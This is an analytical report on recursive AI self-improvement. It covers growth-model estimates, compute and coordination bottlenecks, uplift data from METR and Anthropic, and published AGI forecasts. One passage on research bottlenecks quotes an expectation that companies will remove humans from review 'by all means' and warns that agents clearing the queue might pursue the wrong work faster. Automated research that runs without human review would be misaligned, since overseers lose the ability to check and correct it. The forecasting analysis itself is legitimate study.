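A loop that needs to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself has a strength of 0.1 to 0.2. With r at 1, the formula in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* then implies that AI raised research effort by a factor of only 1.3 to 1.6 between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.8. This conversion is ours, not Naam's, but it allows a comparison with other evidence. The table shows the same calculation for four other estimates. For October 2026, we assume a gain of 25 ECI points since Claude 3.7 Sonnet, or 15 points a year.

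| Source of the estimate | Rise in research effort | ECI points gained | Strength of the loop | How many times stronger it must be |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naam's range, translated | 1.3x to 1.6x | 16 | 0.1 to 0.2 | 5 to 10 |
| Merged code at Anthropic, July | Above 2x | 16 | Above 0.28 | Under 3.6 |
| METR's assessment of Anthropic, October | 2.4x | 25 | 0.23 | 4.4 |
| Anthropic staff on Mythos Preview | 4x | 16 | 0.56 | 1.8 |
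| Anthropic staff polls, October | 12x | 25 | 0.65 | 1.5 |

The merged-code estimate comes from Thomas Kwa of METR, who argued that an eightfold rise in the code each contributor merges per day implies a labour uplift above 2x. The 2.4x figure is the research speed that would produce METR's estimate of AI's effect on Anthropic's pace under the previous section's assumptions.

In the rows based on merged code and staff reports, a gain in people's productivity counts as an equal gain in research effort, which ignores their need for chips. If effort grows only with the square root of labour, the two staff reports give strengths of 0.28 and 0.32, close to METR's 0.23. The November evidence therefore suggests that the loop must be about three to four times stronger to sustain itself, a smaller increase than Naam thought necessary.

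These are averages since early 2025, and the latest gains may be larger. In Anthropic's polls, the reported uplift doubled from 6x to 12x between Mythos 5 and the best internal model in October. If the models were 5 to 10 points apart, that doubling implies a strength of 0.45 to 0.9 if the reported uplift is taken at face value, or half as much under the square-root rule (our calculation). The loop would pass the threshold only at the top of that range and with r above about 1.1. The polls are also very weak evidence.

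METR's findings most directly challenge Naam's premise that progress had not accelerated, though only for Anthropic. Outsiders can learn almost nothing new from them about diminishing returns, because Anthropic redacted the estimates of algorithmic progress. OpenAI's 100-fold increase could even be evidence against an explosion. If research effort is now growing much faster than 3x a year and methods aren't improving correspondingly faster, r is lower than the older data suggest.

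### Whether, how long and how far

The word "explosion" covers three questions: whether progress speeds up, how long it keeps speeding up, and how far it gets before software reaches its limits. The value of r determines the answer to the first, but the answers to the other two can still vary enormously. Each case in the table below starts with a doubling time of 4.5 months, and the last two columns show the efficiency gain and time needed for progress to become ten times as fast.

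| λ | β | r | Each doubling compared with the last | Efficiency gain needed | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.40 | 1.01 | 1.4 | 76% | 370x | 17 months |
| 1.00 | 0.72 | 1.4 | 82% | 3,700x | 23 months |
| 0.60 | 0.50 | 1.2 | 93% | 10 billion x | 5 years |
| 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.8 | 107% | Never happens | Never happens |

The top row uses averages of Ho and Whitfill's estimates and gives 17 months, the result Chan and colleagues report. By then, a year of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks. But a λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers would more than double the pace, whereas growth models usually cap λ at 1 because researchers duplicate work. The second row applies that cap and keeps r the same, which adds six months. We calculated every row except the top one.

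Better algorithms cut the training needed to match GPT-2's loss by a factor of about 700 between 2019 and 2026. Compared with that, another 370-fold gain is easy to imagine, but a 10-billion-fold gain is much harder to believe. With r at 1.2 and a low λ, software might therefore reach its limits long before progress became ten times as fast.

Progress can also surge without a self-sustaining loop. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI could generate about 10 trillion tokens a day, and that an AI uses about 500,000 tokens to do a day of a researcher's work. If AI matched expert researchers at today's running costs, OpenAI would have the equivalent of about 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten. Leading companies now employ thousands. A shortage of chips for experiments would greatly limit what the AI researchers could do, but full automation could still cause a large jump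 in the pace of progress.

Suppose the jump is tenfold and r is only 0.8. The pace would start to fall immediately after the jump, but the first ten doublings would still take about six months instead of 3.75 years (our calculation). Many people would call that an explosion. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's case for an explosion, as Noahpinion quotes it, is largely about such a jump. He expects each automated researcher to do roughly 50 times as much work per week as a person, which would matter whatever the value of r.

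Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) focused on whether progress would speed up, and concluded that feedback could overcome diminishing returns. Davidson and Tom Houlden followed it with a model that also includes the initial jump and the distance to the limits of software. They thought a software intelligence explosion would probably (about 60%) compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, but gave only about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten years into that time. Their forecast is much less dramatic than the infinite curve because the limits of software end the acceleration in their model.

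Ord lists several limits at which growth might level off, including the best possible neural network, the best possible silicon chip and the available training data. The best possible neural network could fall well short of the highest intelligence that physics allows, and its limit could differ from one kind of work to another. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* considers a case in which AI becomes superhuman at optimising algorithms but improves slowly at messier work. Algorithmic efficiency could then accelerate for years without a similar acceleration in the economy.

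## Testing for bottlenecks

A self-improvement loop that sustains itself in a growth model can still stall in practice if research depends on something AI can't supply more of. The simplest test is to estimate the share of research time that AI can't speed up. By Amdahl's law, if that share is 10%, research can become at most ten times as fast, however quickly AI does the rest.

Benjamin Jones's *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* models AI's effect on research with three quantities: the share of tasks AI performs, how productive it is at them, and how strong the bottlenecks are. The tenfold limit holds only while AI's share of tasks stays fixed.

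### When the human share shrinks

In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Karthik Tadepalli (2026) estimates how quickly the human share of research work could fall. He assumes that AI can do every research task up to the length of its time horizon and none that are longer. He uses the time people took on 96 of METR's tasks to estimate how working hours are spread across short and long tasks. His central estimate is that each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60% of the work that still needs people.

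If people now had to do 10% of the work, one doubling would cut that to 4% and a second to 1.6%. The limit on research speed would rise from 10x to about 25x and then to about 60x (our calculation).

The limit could also be higher than the simple test suggests. In Tadepalli's model it is

maximum speed = (1 / human share)^(1 / (1 − σ))

where σ (sigma) is the elasticity of substitution, a measure of how easily more of one input makes up for less of another. If σ is 0, research needs every task in fixed proportions, and a human share of 10% gives the familiar 10x. With Tadepalli's central value of 0.61, the same share gives about 370x (our calculation).

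AI can approach that maximum only if it supplies enough labour for the automated tasks. Automating more tasks without making AI more efficient spreads the same chips over more work. Tadepalli therefore calculates separate returns for capability and efficiency, and both must exceed 1 for a software intelligence explosion. His central estimates are 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency. When he varied the inputs across their plausible ranges, both returns exceeded 1 in 49% of simulations, though he warns against treating the 49% as a probability. Efficiency had the lower return in 80% of the simulations.

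If task length is a good guide to what AI can do, then hard-to-automate tasks look like a smaller obstacle than slow gains in efficiency. But it is a doubtful guide for research. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested still had days left when they settled on bad ideas. A person may take only ten minutes to decide to abandon a project, yet an AI with a longer time horizon still might not be able to make that decision.

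If people were the bottleneck, agents' finished work would pile up waiting for someone to review it or decide what to do next, and adding agents would only lengthen the queue. One professor interviewed for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) expected companies to respond by trying to remove the humans "by all means". A company that let agents make decisions to clear the queue might then pursue the wrong work faster.

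### Unlimited researchers and a fixed number of chips

Researchers also need chips for their trials, and a software intelligence explosion has to make do with roughly the chips that already exist. Economists describe such a case with a production function that has a constant elasticity of substitution. With equal weights on the two inputs, it is

pace = (0.5 × C^ρ + 0.5 × L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1) / σ

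C is experiment compute and L is research labour, both set to 1 today. If the elasticity σ is below 1, ρ (rho) is negative, so L^ρ shrinks towards zero as labour grows. With compute fixed at 1, the pace can't exceed 0.5^(1/ρ). An elasticity of 0.5 makes ρ equal to −1 and the ceiling 2x. An elasticity of 0.71 makes ρ about −0.4 and the ceiling about 5.7x.

The table gives the pace of software progress for different amounts of labour (all our calculations).

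| Elasticity | 10x labour | 100x labour | 1,000x labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8x | 2.0x | 2.0x | 2x |
| 0.71 | 2.4x | 3.9x | 4.9x | 5.7x |
| 0.83 | 2.8x | 6.0x | 10x | 32x |
| 1 | 3.2x | 10x | 32x | No limit |

The bottom row is the square-root rule used earlier to convert labour uplift into research speed. At ten times today's labour, the last three rows are too close together for any existing measurement of a company's pace to distinguish, but at 1,000 times they differ by more than a factor of six. We therefore can't locate the ceiling using evidence from 2026, and METR's tentative finding of no major bottleneck at Anthropic for 12 months is consistent with any of the three rows.

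Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) sets out this argument and responds to it. The elasticity of 0.71 comes from US manufacturing, and estimates from across the economy imply ceilings between 2x and about 100x. Forethought finds a ceiling below 10x implausible for AI research and thinks the elasticity most likely lies between 0.83 and 1. AI researchers can test an idea on a much smaller model, which has no real equivalent in a washing-machine factory. Economists also usually observe the ratio of labour to capital changing by a factor of about two, so nobody has tested the formula on changes anywhere near 1,000-fold.

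Reducing the compute each experiment needs is a more direct way around the limit. When algorithms become twice as efficient, a company can run twice as many experiments at the same level of capability on the same chips. A sceptic can reply that the experiments that matter are nearly as large as the biggest training runs. Better algorithms don't increase the number of these large experiments, because the company uses the savings to make its biggest models more capable.

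Forethought answers that training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the number of near-frontier experiments the world could run has fallen over the past ten years. If these experiments were essential, algorithmic progress should have slowed, but it did not. This is good evidence that a lack of experiments does not strictly limit progress. A milder limit could have gone unnoticed because companies were hiring quickly over the same period, and the additional researchers could have offset it.

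### What company data show

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the elasticity of substitution between compute and research labor from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. A company that wants to keep costs down buys more of whichever input gets cheaper, and the size of that shift shows how easily one input can replace the other.

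Measuring the input as raw compute gave an estimated elasticity of substitution between compute and labour of 2.58. At that value, if wages doubled relative to the price of compute, companies would use about six times as much research compute per employee (2^2.58). If this estimate is right, compute and labour are good substitutes, and limited compute would not cap progress.

The estimated elasticity was −0.10 when the input was measured as the number of near-frontier experiments a company could afford. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments. The two results differ because compute became much cheaper relative to wages, while a frontier-sized experiment became more expensive.

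Neither figure is reliable enough to use in a forecast. Both rest on 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, and Whitfill and Wu had to estimate many of the wages. They also had no yearly data on research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute. That assumption fixes the number of near-frontier experiments, so they concede that the second estimate "could be badly wrong".

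An experiment inside a company could give better evidence. Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025) proposes giving research teams randomly chosen compute budgets. If a company also varied the number of agents per team, it could see whether more agents make up for fewer chips. To settle the disagreement about frontier experiments, it would have to test improvements found in small models at several larger sizes. If the best ideas at small scale usually remained the best at larger scales, researchers could do most of their work on small models. Chan and colleagues call the present evidence mixed, because developers already extrapolate from very small runs but some small experiments may reveal little about the largest models.

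Limited compute can prevent an explosion even when the elasticity is 1 and there is no ceiling. In one of Ho and Whitfill's calculations, compute has a weight of two-thirds in research, so doubling labour alone raises research effort by 26% (2^(1/3) ≈ 1.26). The effective returns to research fall to about a third, which puts them below the threshold for a self-sustaining loop.

If a company is short of compute for experiments, adding agents would lead to more proposals and longer waits for chips without increasing the number of useful results. *SplatLab* (2026), which describes a system that automates research in one area of computer vision, claims that the system's rate of discovery already depends on the capacity of its chips and no longer on researchers' time. At a large developer, the clearest sign of a shortage would be a decision to move chips from paying customers to research. Researchers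 raised this trade-off in 10 of Field and colleagues' 25 interviews, and one suggested that $100,000 of compute might do work worth $1 million in research salaries.

### Dividing the work among millions

More chips wouldn't remove every limit on a large workforce. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Phil Trammell (2026) gives the example of engineers trying to make a robot factory more productive. No number of engineers could double its productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test an improvement, probably several times over.

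The usual growth model has no such ceiling, because every further doubling of researchers speeds up progress by the same proportion. Trammell, who is head of economics at Epoch AI, replaces research effort in the model with

effective effort = the smaller of raw effort and the effort that can usefully work in parallel

The second quantity depends on what he calls parallelization technology, the tools for dividing work, coordinating it and combining the results. Anthropic's software for running teams of agents is one example. If these tools improve as fast as raw effort grows, the usual model's results still hold. If they improve more slowly, but faster than the technology as a whole, an explosion still happens but takes longer. If they improve only fast enough for steady exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate only once.

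Trammell gives no figure for the delay and says the parameter that determines it has "barely been studied". The earlier growth formula can illustrate how long the delay might be. With λ at 1 and β at 0.72, progress became ten times as fast after 23 months. If the ceiling instead applies from the start, and each doubling of software efficiency raises it by only 0.9 of a doubling, the growth rate becomes A^(0.9 − 0.72) and the same acceleration takes 35 months. At 0.8 of a doubling it takes more than six years, and at 0.72 it never happens (all our calculations). A small shortfall in coordination could therefore matter as much as the value of r.

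Part of the ceiling comes from experiments that have to wait for earlier ones. *AutoResearch at Production Scale* (2026) describes two automated research systems in industrial use, one of which took 9 to 19 hours per iteration. In three weeks of continuous running, that system could complete only 26 to 56 iterations one after another (our calculation), however many others ran in parallel. The rest of the ceiling comes from coordination. Copies of one model tend to share blind spots, so a thousand of them may propose the same few ideas. A footnote in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) adds that a growing workforce would probably do the easily divided tasks first, leaving each additional researcher less work that could be done in parallel.

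AIs that do research do have advantages over people here. A new copy can start with everything its colleagues know, without years of training, and can read all their experiment logs. Trammell expects this to produce a large one-time increase in how many can work together. In Epoch AI's *Economics of AI*, he also suggests that a company could run a few larger minds instead of many small ones, which would leave less to coordinate.

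He proposes testing the limit by giving ever larger groups of agents the same problem, such as reducing the training time of a small language model, for a fixed period. The period is fixed because progress also slows when the easy improvements run out. METR found earlier that agents nearly stopped improving such a model after a few thousand dollars of spending, but the slowdown could have come from poor coordination, a lack of easy improvements, or both. Inside a company, coordination trouble would show up as a rising share of experiments that repeat earlier ones, even when spare chips were available.

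### The length of a training run

As an invented example, suppose each generation of models takes nine months of research followed by a three-month training run. If AI did the research instantly, a new generation could arrive every three months, four times as often as before, and any further speedup would require shorter training runs.

A company could shorten its training runs by using efficiency gains for speed instead of for a better model. If training became three times as efficient in a year, a one-month run on the same chips could match what a three-month run achieves today, but that would use up the whole year's gain. The other way to shorten the loop is to improve an existing model, which avoids a new pretraining run.

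Small experiments can also be slow, and automated systems can waste them. *AutoResearch at Production Scale* reports that 18% of more than 60 iterations in the slower system achieved nothing, which wasted at least 97 hours of running time (our calculation). The developers added a step that checks for bugs before a job starts, so that a mistake wastes minutes instead of most of a day.

If training time were the bottleneck, researchers would have a growing number of proven improvements that no finished model yet included. The time between models would stop shrinking once it neared the length of a training run, even as the research before each run got faster. A long wait between models isn't enough to show that training time is the bottleneck, since a company might also be waiting for safety tests.

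### Choosing the right experiments

If one trial in twenty leads to an improvement, a team with enough research taste to raise that to one in ten would find twice as many improvements with the same compute.

Forethought cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if everyone at their company were as good as its best employee instead of its median one. The median guess was six times. Eight guesses are weak evidence, but they suggest that the manufacturing estimates may put the limit too low because they cover only the effect of adding workers, not of making them smarter.

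Many mediocre researchers may never match one brilliant one, so it matters how good AI's own research taste is. The evidence is mixed. Chan and colleagues cite work in which AI was sometimes better than human experts at predicting which research ideas would succeed, but the agents in the NeurIPS test threw out their best ideas after weak trials. Predicting which written proposals will work is the easier task, because someone has already framed the question and decided what counts as success. *AutoResearch at Production Scale* reports a similar division of labour, in which people design the evaluations and decide when to change direction while agents carry out the experiments.

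A company could measure how much research taste limits automation by letting people choose half of its experiments and AI the other half, with equal compute for each. If the experiments people chose kept producing more improvements, AI's taste would still be limiting automation. If the company ran far more experiments without finding more improvements, that would also suggest taste is the limit, though it could instead mean that ideas were getting harder to find.

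### Waiting for the outside world

Most experiments in AI research run on computers, which makes the field unusually easy to speed up. In other fields, AI can design experiments faster than anyone can carry them out. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) predicts that large numbers of artificial researchers will help with the thinking in every field but will still have to run experiments and collect data. Blekhman, in *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, lists delays that more intelligence would hardly shorten: permission to study people or animals and agreements to share data take many months, and revising a paper can take years.

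The usual answer to slow experiments is to run many at once. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) acknowledges that this could make progress in physical fields faster than its framework implies. Parallel trials work well for screening thousands of candidate drugs, but less well when each experiment depends on the last, because a laboratory of any size can run only 26 two-week experiments in sequence each year.

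For AI developers, slow feedback mostly limits what the models get good at, so self-improvement could speed up progress in programming and mathematics much more than in other work. This would matter for forecasts of when AI will match people in every occupation. A developer facing this limit would see its models' scores on quickly checked tasks improve faster than their results in customers' long projects, and its teams would spend more of their time waiting for outside experts and trial results.

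### Chips and power plants

A company that needs more chips can order them, but chips and power plants take years to build. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* assumes that each tenfold increase in a developer's stock of compute adds a year to the wait. On that assumption, a very large cluster would arrive around 2035 instead of around 2030.

Slower growth in computing power could affect research before it affects the largest models. Epoch AI points out that developers could keep training compute growing 5x a year for another year or two by giving training a larger share of their chips. That would leave a smaller share for experiments, so researchers would wait longer for each one, but someone tracking only the largest training runs would see no slowdown.

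*Twenty Years from RSI to Takeoff*, a forum post, gives one of the slowest forecasts. It predicts that AGI built between 2028 and 2032 would learn slowly, because with current methods AI gains deep new skills mainly when developers build a new model. Growth in compute would also slow from about 2032. Building a new model would become 1,000 times faster only after a huge expansion of industry, around 2050. According to the post, however, someone could invent a faster-learning kind of AI at any time, which would eliminate most of the wait.

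Better software can partly substitute for new hardware in the meantime. Whitfill and Wu mention AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind coding agent that found ways to cut the training time of language models by 1%. A 1% saving can't replace a new data centre, but it applies to existing chips immediately, and many such savings can add up.

Late chip deliveries would be stronger evidence that hardware was limiting research if experiment compute per researcher fell while total compute was behind schedule, and if teams were cancelling trials they had already judged worth running. Late deliveries alone wouldn't show this, because a developer might have chips to spare.

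## Turning the evidence into dates: the published forecasts

After choosing a milestone, a forecaster has to estimate how far AI is from it, how fast AI is approaching it, and whether feedback or bottlenecks will change that speed. Each estimate could be badly wrong, so a useful forecast gives a range of dates and the probability of each.

### From three guesses to a range of dates

The AI Futures Project uses a simple calculation to forecast Automated Coder, its milestone for fully automated coding at an AI company. The calculation starts from coding uplift, the factor by which AI multiplies programmers' productivity, and assumes that the gain above 1x grows exponentially. In August 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo, the project's director, estimated that uplift was 2x, that the gain was doubling every five months, and that AI could replace the coders once uplift reached about 20x. On those estimates,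 the gain has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings (log₂ 19), or 21 months, so the milestone would arrive in May 2028. *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, an article from the careers-advice charity 80,000 Hours, uses this projection in its own forecast.

Nobody knows these values well. In Anthropic's staff surveys, coding uplift rose from 1.25x to 4x in seven months, while METR's trials with developers found much smaller gains. We calculated the table by keeping the 20x target and varying the other two values.

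| Uplift in August 2026 | Gain doubles every 3.5 months | Every 5 months | Every 8 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5x | February 2028 | October 2028 | February 2030 |
| 2x | November 2027 | May 2028 | June 2029 |
| 4x | May 2027 | September 2027 | May 2028 |

If all nine cases were equally likely, the median date would be May 2028, with a one-in-three chance of arrival by the end of 2027. A Monte Carlo simulation repeats this kind of calculation thousands of times, drawing each value at random from a range the forecaster chose. The probability of arrival by a given date is the share of runs in which the milestone arrives by then.

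The nine cases aren't equally likely. AI gave programmers almost no help in early 2025, so uplift would have had to grow quickly to reach 4x by August 2026, which makes the bottom right-hand case hard to believe. A simulation that draws the two values independently will include many histories this implausible.

### The three stages of the AI Futures Model

The full model has many more parameters. In the first stage, the AI Futures Project extends METR's time-horizon trend to the horizon they think an Automated Coder would need. They slow the trend to account for slower growth in compute and staff, and speed it up to account for AI's help with research. They also allow each doubling of the horizon to be easier than the last, because an AI that beat people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon. In August they added coding uplift and revenue as alternative guides, since nobody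 knows how long a horizon an Automated Coder needs.

The second stage runs from Automated Coder to Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), an AI that also matches the best human researcher's research taste. Its length depends on how much automated coding speeds up research when chips for experiments are scarce, how good AI's taste already is, and how quickly it improves. In the third stage, AI does all the research. Progress speeds up if AI's taste improves faster than ideas get harder to find. Some simulated runs go from SAR to superintelligence in months, while in others the acceleration fades until the company gets more chips.

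Only some of the parameter values come from data, and the authors describe the rest as intuitive guesses. Each author chooses a set of values and adjusts the model's result by hand. In December 2025, Eli Lifland's settings gave a median arrival date of late 2030 for Automated Coder. He moved the median to mid-2032 to allow for mistakes in the model and possible shortages of data. He put a 10% chance on arrival by mid-2027 and a 90% chance by 2085.

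80,000 Hours gives a reason why the range stretches as late as 2085. Compute and research staff can't keep growing at present rates much beyond 2030, so the chance of reaching AGI in any one year is highest while they are growing fastest. If AGI hasn't arrived by the early 2030s, it could take much longer.

### The November update

Lifland and colleagues read METR's assessment of Anthropic as implying that AI had raised the company's pace of progress to 1.7x. Such a speedup had been very unlikely in the AI Futures Model. Even with Kokotajlo's settings, the most bullish in the group, fewer than 4% of runs reached 1.7x by November 2026.

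The updated forecast uses the same model but keeps only the runs that match the new figure. In those runs, the median date for SAR is February 2027. Also requiring a speed-up of 1.2x in May 2026 moves the dates later, because most runs that reach 1.7x in November are growing faster than a rise from 1.2x in May would imply.

Filtering treats 1.7x as a known fact, although METR wouldn't be surprised by a total speed-up anywhere from 1.3x to 3x. Someone who trusted the model would also doubt the measurement. Suppose, for illustration, that METR was five times as likely to report this result if the speed-up had reached 1.7x as if it hadn't. The model's 4% probability would then rise to only 17%. If METR was 20 times as likely to report it, the probability would rise to 45%. Anyone more confident than that in the 1.7x figure must think the model was wrong. Lifland and colleagues think it was,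 but they couldn't determine which part of it was wrong. Because the model misjudged the present, its forecasts for the next year are doubtful even after filtering.

They also tried simpler methods, most of which ignore any further speed-up from automation.

| Method | Date for SAR | Main reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, filtered on 1.7x | February 2027 | Relies on runs that the model had considered very unlikely |
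| Recent trend in research taste | July or September 2027 | Assumes that the recent pace continues |
| Growth in research uplift per point on the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 | The later date relies on staff reports, the earlier one on AI having given no real help a year ago |
| Tom Davidson's simple model | Some time in 2027 | Assumes that a software intelligence explosion happens |
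| Anthropic's automation levels | Late 2027 | Uses the company's ratings of its own work |
| Labour uplift reported by staff | Mid-2028 | Staff may overestimate the uplift, though growth could also be faster than exponential |

After weighing these results, all the authors consider it likely that SAR will arrive in 2027. They give a 35% to 65% chance that TED-AI, which would match top human experts at virtually all cognitive work, will arrive before 2028. Both forecasts assume no substantial deliberate slowdown. In August, Kokotajlo had given a 50% chance of SAR before 2029. Lifland's median moved from about 2030 to 2027, according to Mowshowitz. Mowshowitz thinks the group has gone somewhat too far, but he would be surprised if nothing close to a SAR existed by the end of 2028, provided nobody slows development down.

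The 2027 dates depend heavily on research taste. In the typical filtered run, AI had already matched the taste of a median human researcher by September 2026. A test called TasteVal gives this some support. Exame's *IA pode começar a melhorar a si mesma antes do esperado* (2026) explains that the test gave 20 models eight problems from AI development. The models proposed experiments, a standard coding agent ran them, and the models interpreted the results. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 matched the best attempts of human experts with less than half the experiment compute.

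TasteVal estimates that this efficiency has doubled every three months since December 2025, while the quality of the final results has doubled only every 14.6 months. At these rates, an eightfold improvement would take nine months for efficiency and more than three and a half years for quality, so a forecaster who uses TasteVal has to decide which measure better represents taste. The test problems were also ready-made and chosen to give quick answers, unlike the open-ended questions in the NeurIPS test.

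### Other current forecasts

80,000 Hours estimates a better than even chance of AGI by 2035. One of its methods extrapolates AI companies' revenue, which is harder to game than a benchmark. The leading companies together earn about $100 billion a year, and the charity thinks that systems earning $10 trillion a year would probably be close to AGI. That 100-fold increase would take 4.2 years if revenue tripled each year, or 2.7 years at the 5.5x annual growth so far in 2026 (our calculation). In December 2025 the AI Futures Project used a similar method to project that revenue would reach $100 trillion around the end of 2031. But it warned that every earlier fast-growing technology sector had eventually levelled off, and that nobody knows what level of revenue would indicate AGI.

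Company leaders rarely give a date and a probability together. 80,000 Hours quotes Sam Altman of OpenAI saying in July 2026, "We are, like, in the singularity now", which is a claim about the present rather than a forecast. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said in January that AI would surpass people at essentially everything within a few years if the exponential trend continues. Anthropic has also predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027, which Redwood Research judged unlikely after working out what would have to happen first. Google co-founder Sergey Brin said in October that the company was "starting to get onto that RSI treadmill" (recursive self-improvement), according to *2027*, a piece by the blogger therandomarchivist.

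Jack Clark, the Anthropic co-founder, made a more specific forecast in May. He gave a 30% chance by 2027, and about 60% by the end of 2028, that an AI would be able to train a more powerful successor with no human involvement. The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans* summarises his reasons. He thinks most AI research is unglamorous engineering, and that models already excel at it. In an Anthropic test of how much models can speed up the training of a small language model, the average speed-up rose from 2.9x in May 2025 to 52x in April 2026. A person needs four to eight hours to reach 4x. NDTV's *AI Could Start Improving Itself By 2027* (2026) reports that in October, after TasteVal and new results in mathematics, Clark wrote that 2027 had become more likely than 2028.

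The September paper by Chan and colleagues has an unusually broad list of authors, including the academics Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki, and Clark. Its only specific date comes from extrapolations that Chan and colleagues call "tentative".

| Forecaster | Milestone | Date or probability | Condition | Method | Date of statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | SAR | Likely in 2027 | No substantial deliberate slowdown | Model, extrapolations and judgement | November 2026 |
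| Lifland and colleagues | TED-AI | 35% to 65% before 2028 | The same | The same | November 2026 |
| Mowshowitz | SAR | Under 50% in 2027 | None stated for 2027 | Judgement | November 2026 |
| Jack Clark, Anthropic | AI that can train its own successor unaided | 2027 more likely than 2028 | None stated | Benchmark trends and judgement | October 2026 |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | AI better than people at essentially everything | Within a few years | The exponential trend continues | Trend | January 2026 |
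| OpenAI | Automated AI researcher | March 2028 | None stated | Company target | September 2026 |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | AGI | "A few years out" | None stated | Judgement | June 2026 |
| Chan and colleagues | Automation of AI research projects that take people months | Mid-2028 | Recent trends continue | Extrapolation | September 2026 |
| 80,000 Hours | AGI | Over 50% by 2035 | None stated | Trends and judgement | October 2026 |
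| Metaculus | Weakly general AI | August 2028 | None | About 1,800 forecasters | July 2026 |
| Metaculus | General AI | October 2032 | None | About 1,900 forecasters | July 2026 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | AGI | 2050 (median) | AGI arrives before 2100 | Panel survey | April to May 2026 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | AGI | 2047 (median) | AGI arrives before 2100 | Panel survey | April to May 2026 |
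| AI Impacts | Machines that beat people at every task | 2047 (median) | Science continues without major disruption | Survey of researchers | 2023 |
| AI Impacts | Every occupation automatable | 2116 (median) | The same | Survey of researchers | 2023 |

Only the first three rows reflect METR's findings at Anthropic. The surveys give the latest dates in the table, which may be partly because they are older. The institute's panel came about six months before the AI Futures forecast, and the AI Impacts survey about three years before it. Sarma and colleagues note that a similar survey published in 2018 had a median of 2061. They leave open whether the move to 2047 reflects new evidence or an old habit of placing AGI 15 to 25 years away.

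### What forecasters and researchers expect from automated research

Most surveys ask when AGI will arrive, and the answers reveal little about whether people expect AI to speed up its own development. METR (2025) asked about this directly in a pilot study with the Forecasting Research Institute. Eight AI forecasting experts and ten superforecasters estimated the chance that, in some two-year period before 2029, effective compute would grow as much as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The experts' median was 20% and the superforecasters' was 8%.

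The question sets a high bar. If effective compute had been growing 12x a year (4x from training compute and 3x from methods), it would have to grow about 1,700x a year for two years to meet it. If training compute kept growing 4x a year, better methods would have to supply more than 400x a year (our calculation). METR later found that the pace had doubled at one company, but that is well short of this bar, so it doesn't show that the 20% was too low.

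The forecasters then imagined that AI had outperformed human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month. The superforecasters' median rose to 18%, while the experts' barely moved, to 20.5%. METR concludes that such a result would settle most of the disagreement about acceleration. The two groups would still disagree about the consequences of acceleration. The experts gave a median chance of over 18% to each of four extreme events, such as a halving of world energy use within a year, while the superforecasters gave each less than 0.5%. Assuming a tenfold acceleration didn't close that gap.

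The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites the pilot as evidence that experts disagree, and a sample of 18 people can show little more than that. METR chose the experts for their experience in research or in forecasting AI, and only one had a doctorate in computer science.

Field and colleagues published a larger set of opinions in 2026, from interviews with 25 AI researchers in August and September 2025. Seventeen described much the same path, in which AI first becomes very good at coding, then takes over parts of research and finally works autonomously. They differed on when this would happen, and the academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than the researchers at leading companies. Twenty of the 25 ranked automating AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI.

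The wider field probably agrees less than these participants do. The team invited 182 people and 14% accepted. It found some of them by searching for papers using terms such as "recursive self-improvement" and "intelligence explosion", and ten through personal contacts and recommendations. Researchers who think the idea isn't worth discussing would be unlikely to appear in the sample.

### The case for later dates

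In the version of the slow view that 80,000 Hours considers strongest, AI keeps improving and becomes superhuman at coding and mathematics, but it stays poor at long, vaguely defined work that depends on a lot of context. Such work has no quick, checkable answers for reinforcement learning to reward, and the training text contains few examples of it. Most professional jobs involve a great deal of this work, so people remain the bottleneck. Once AI has automated the checkable tasks, revenue stops growing, free models catch up, and progress slows because investors stop paying for ever larger training runs.

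Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner and former chief AI scientist at Meta, thinks language models are the wrong method. He argued in 2022 that text leaves out facts too obvious to write down, such as that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table, and that even a "GPT-5000" would never learn them. Within months, GPT-3.5 could answer that question fairly consistently. The French outlet Alliancy reported in September 2026 that he still considers language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence. 80,000 Hours notes that he nevertheless expects AGI within "several years". If he is right about the method, AGI could still come soon, but trends in language models wouldn't help predict the date.

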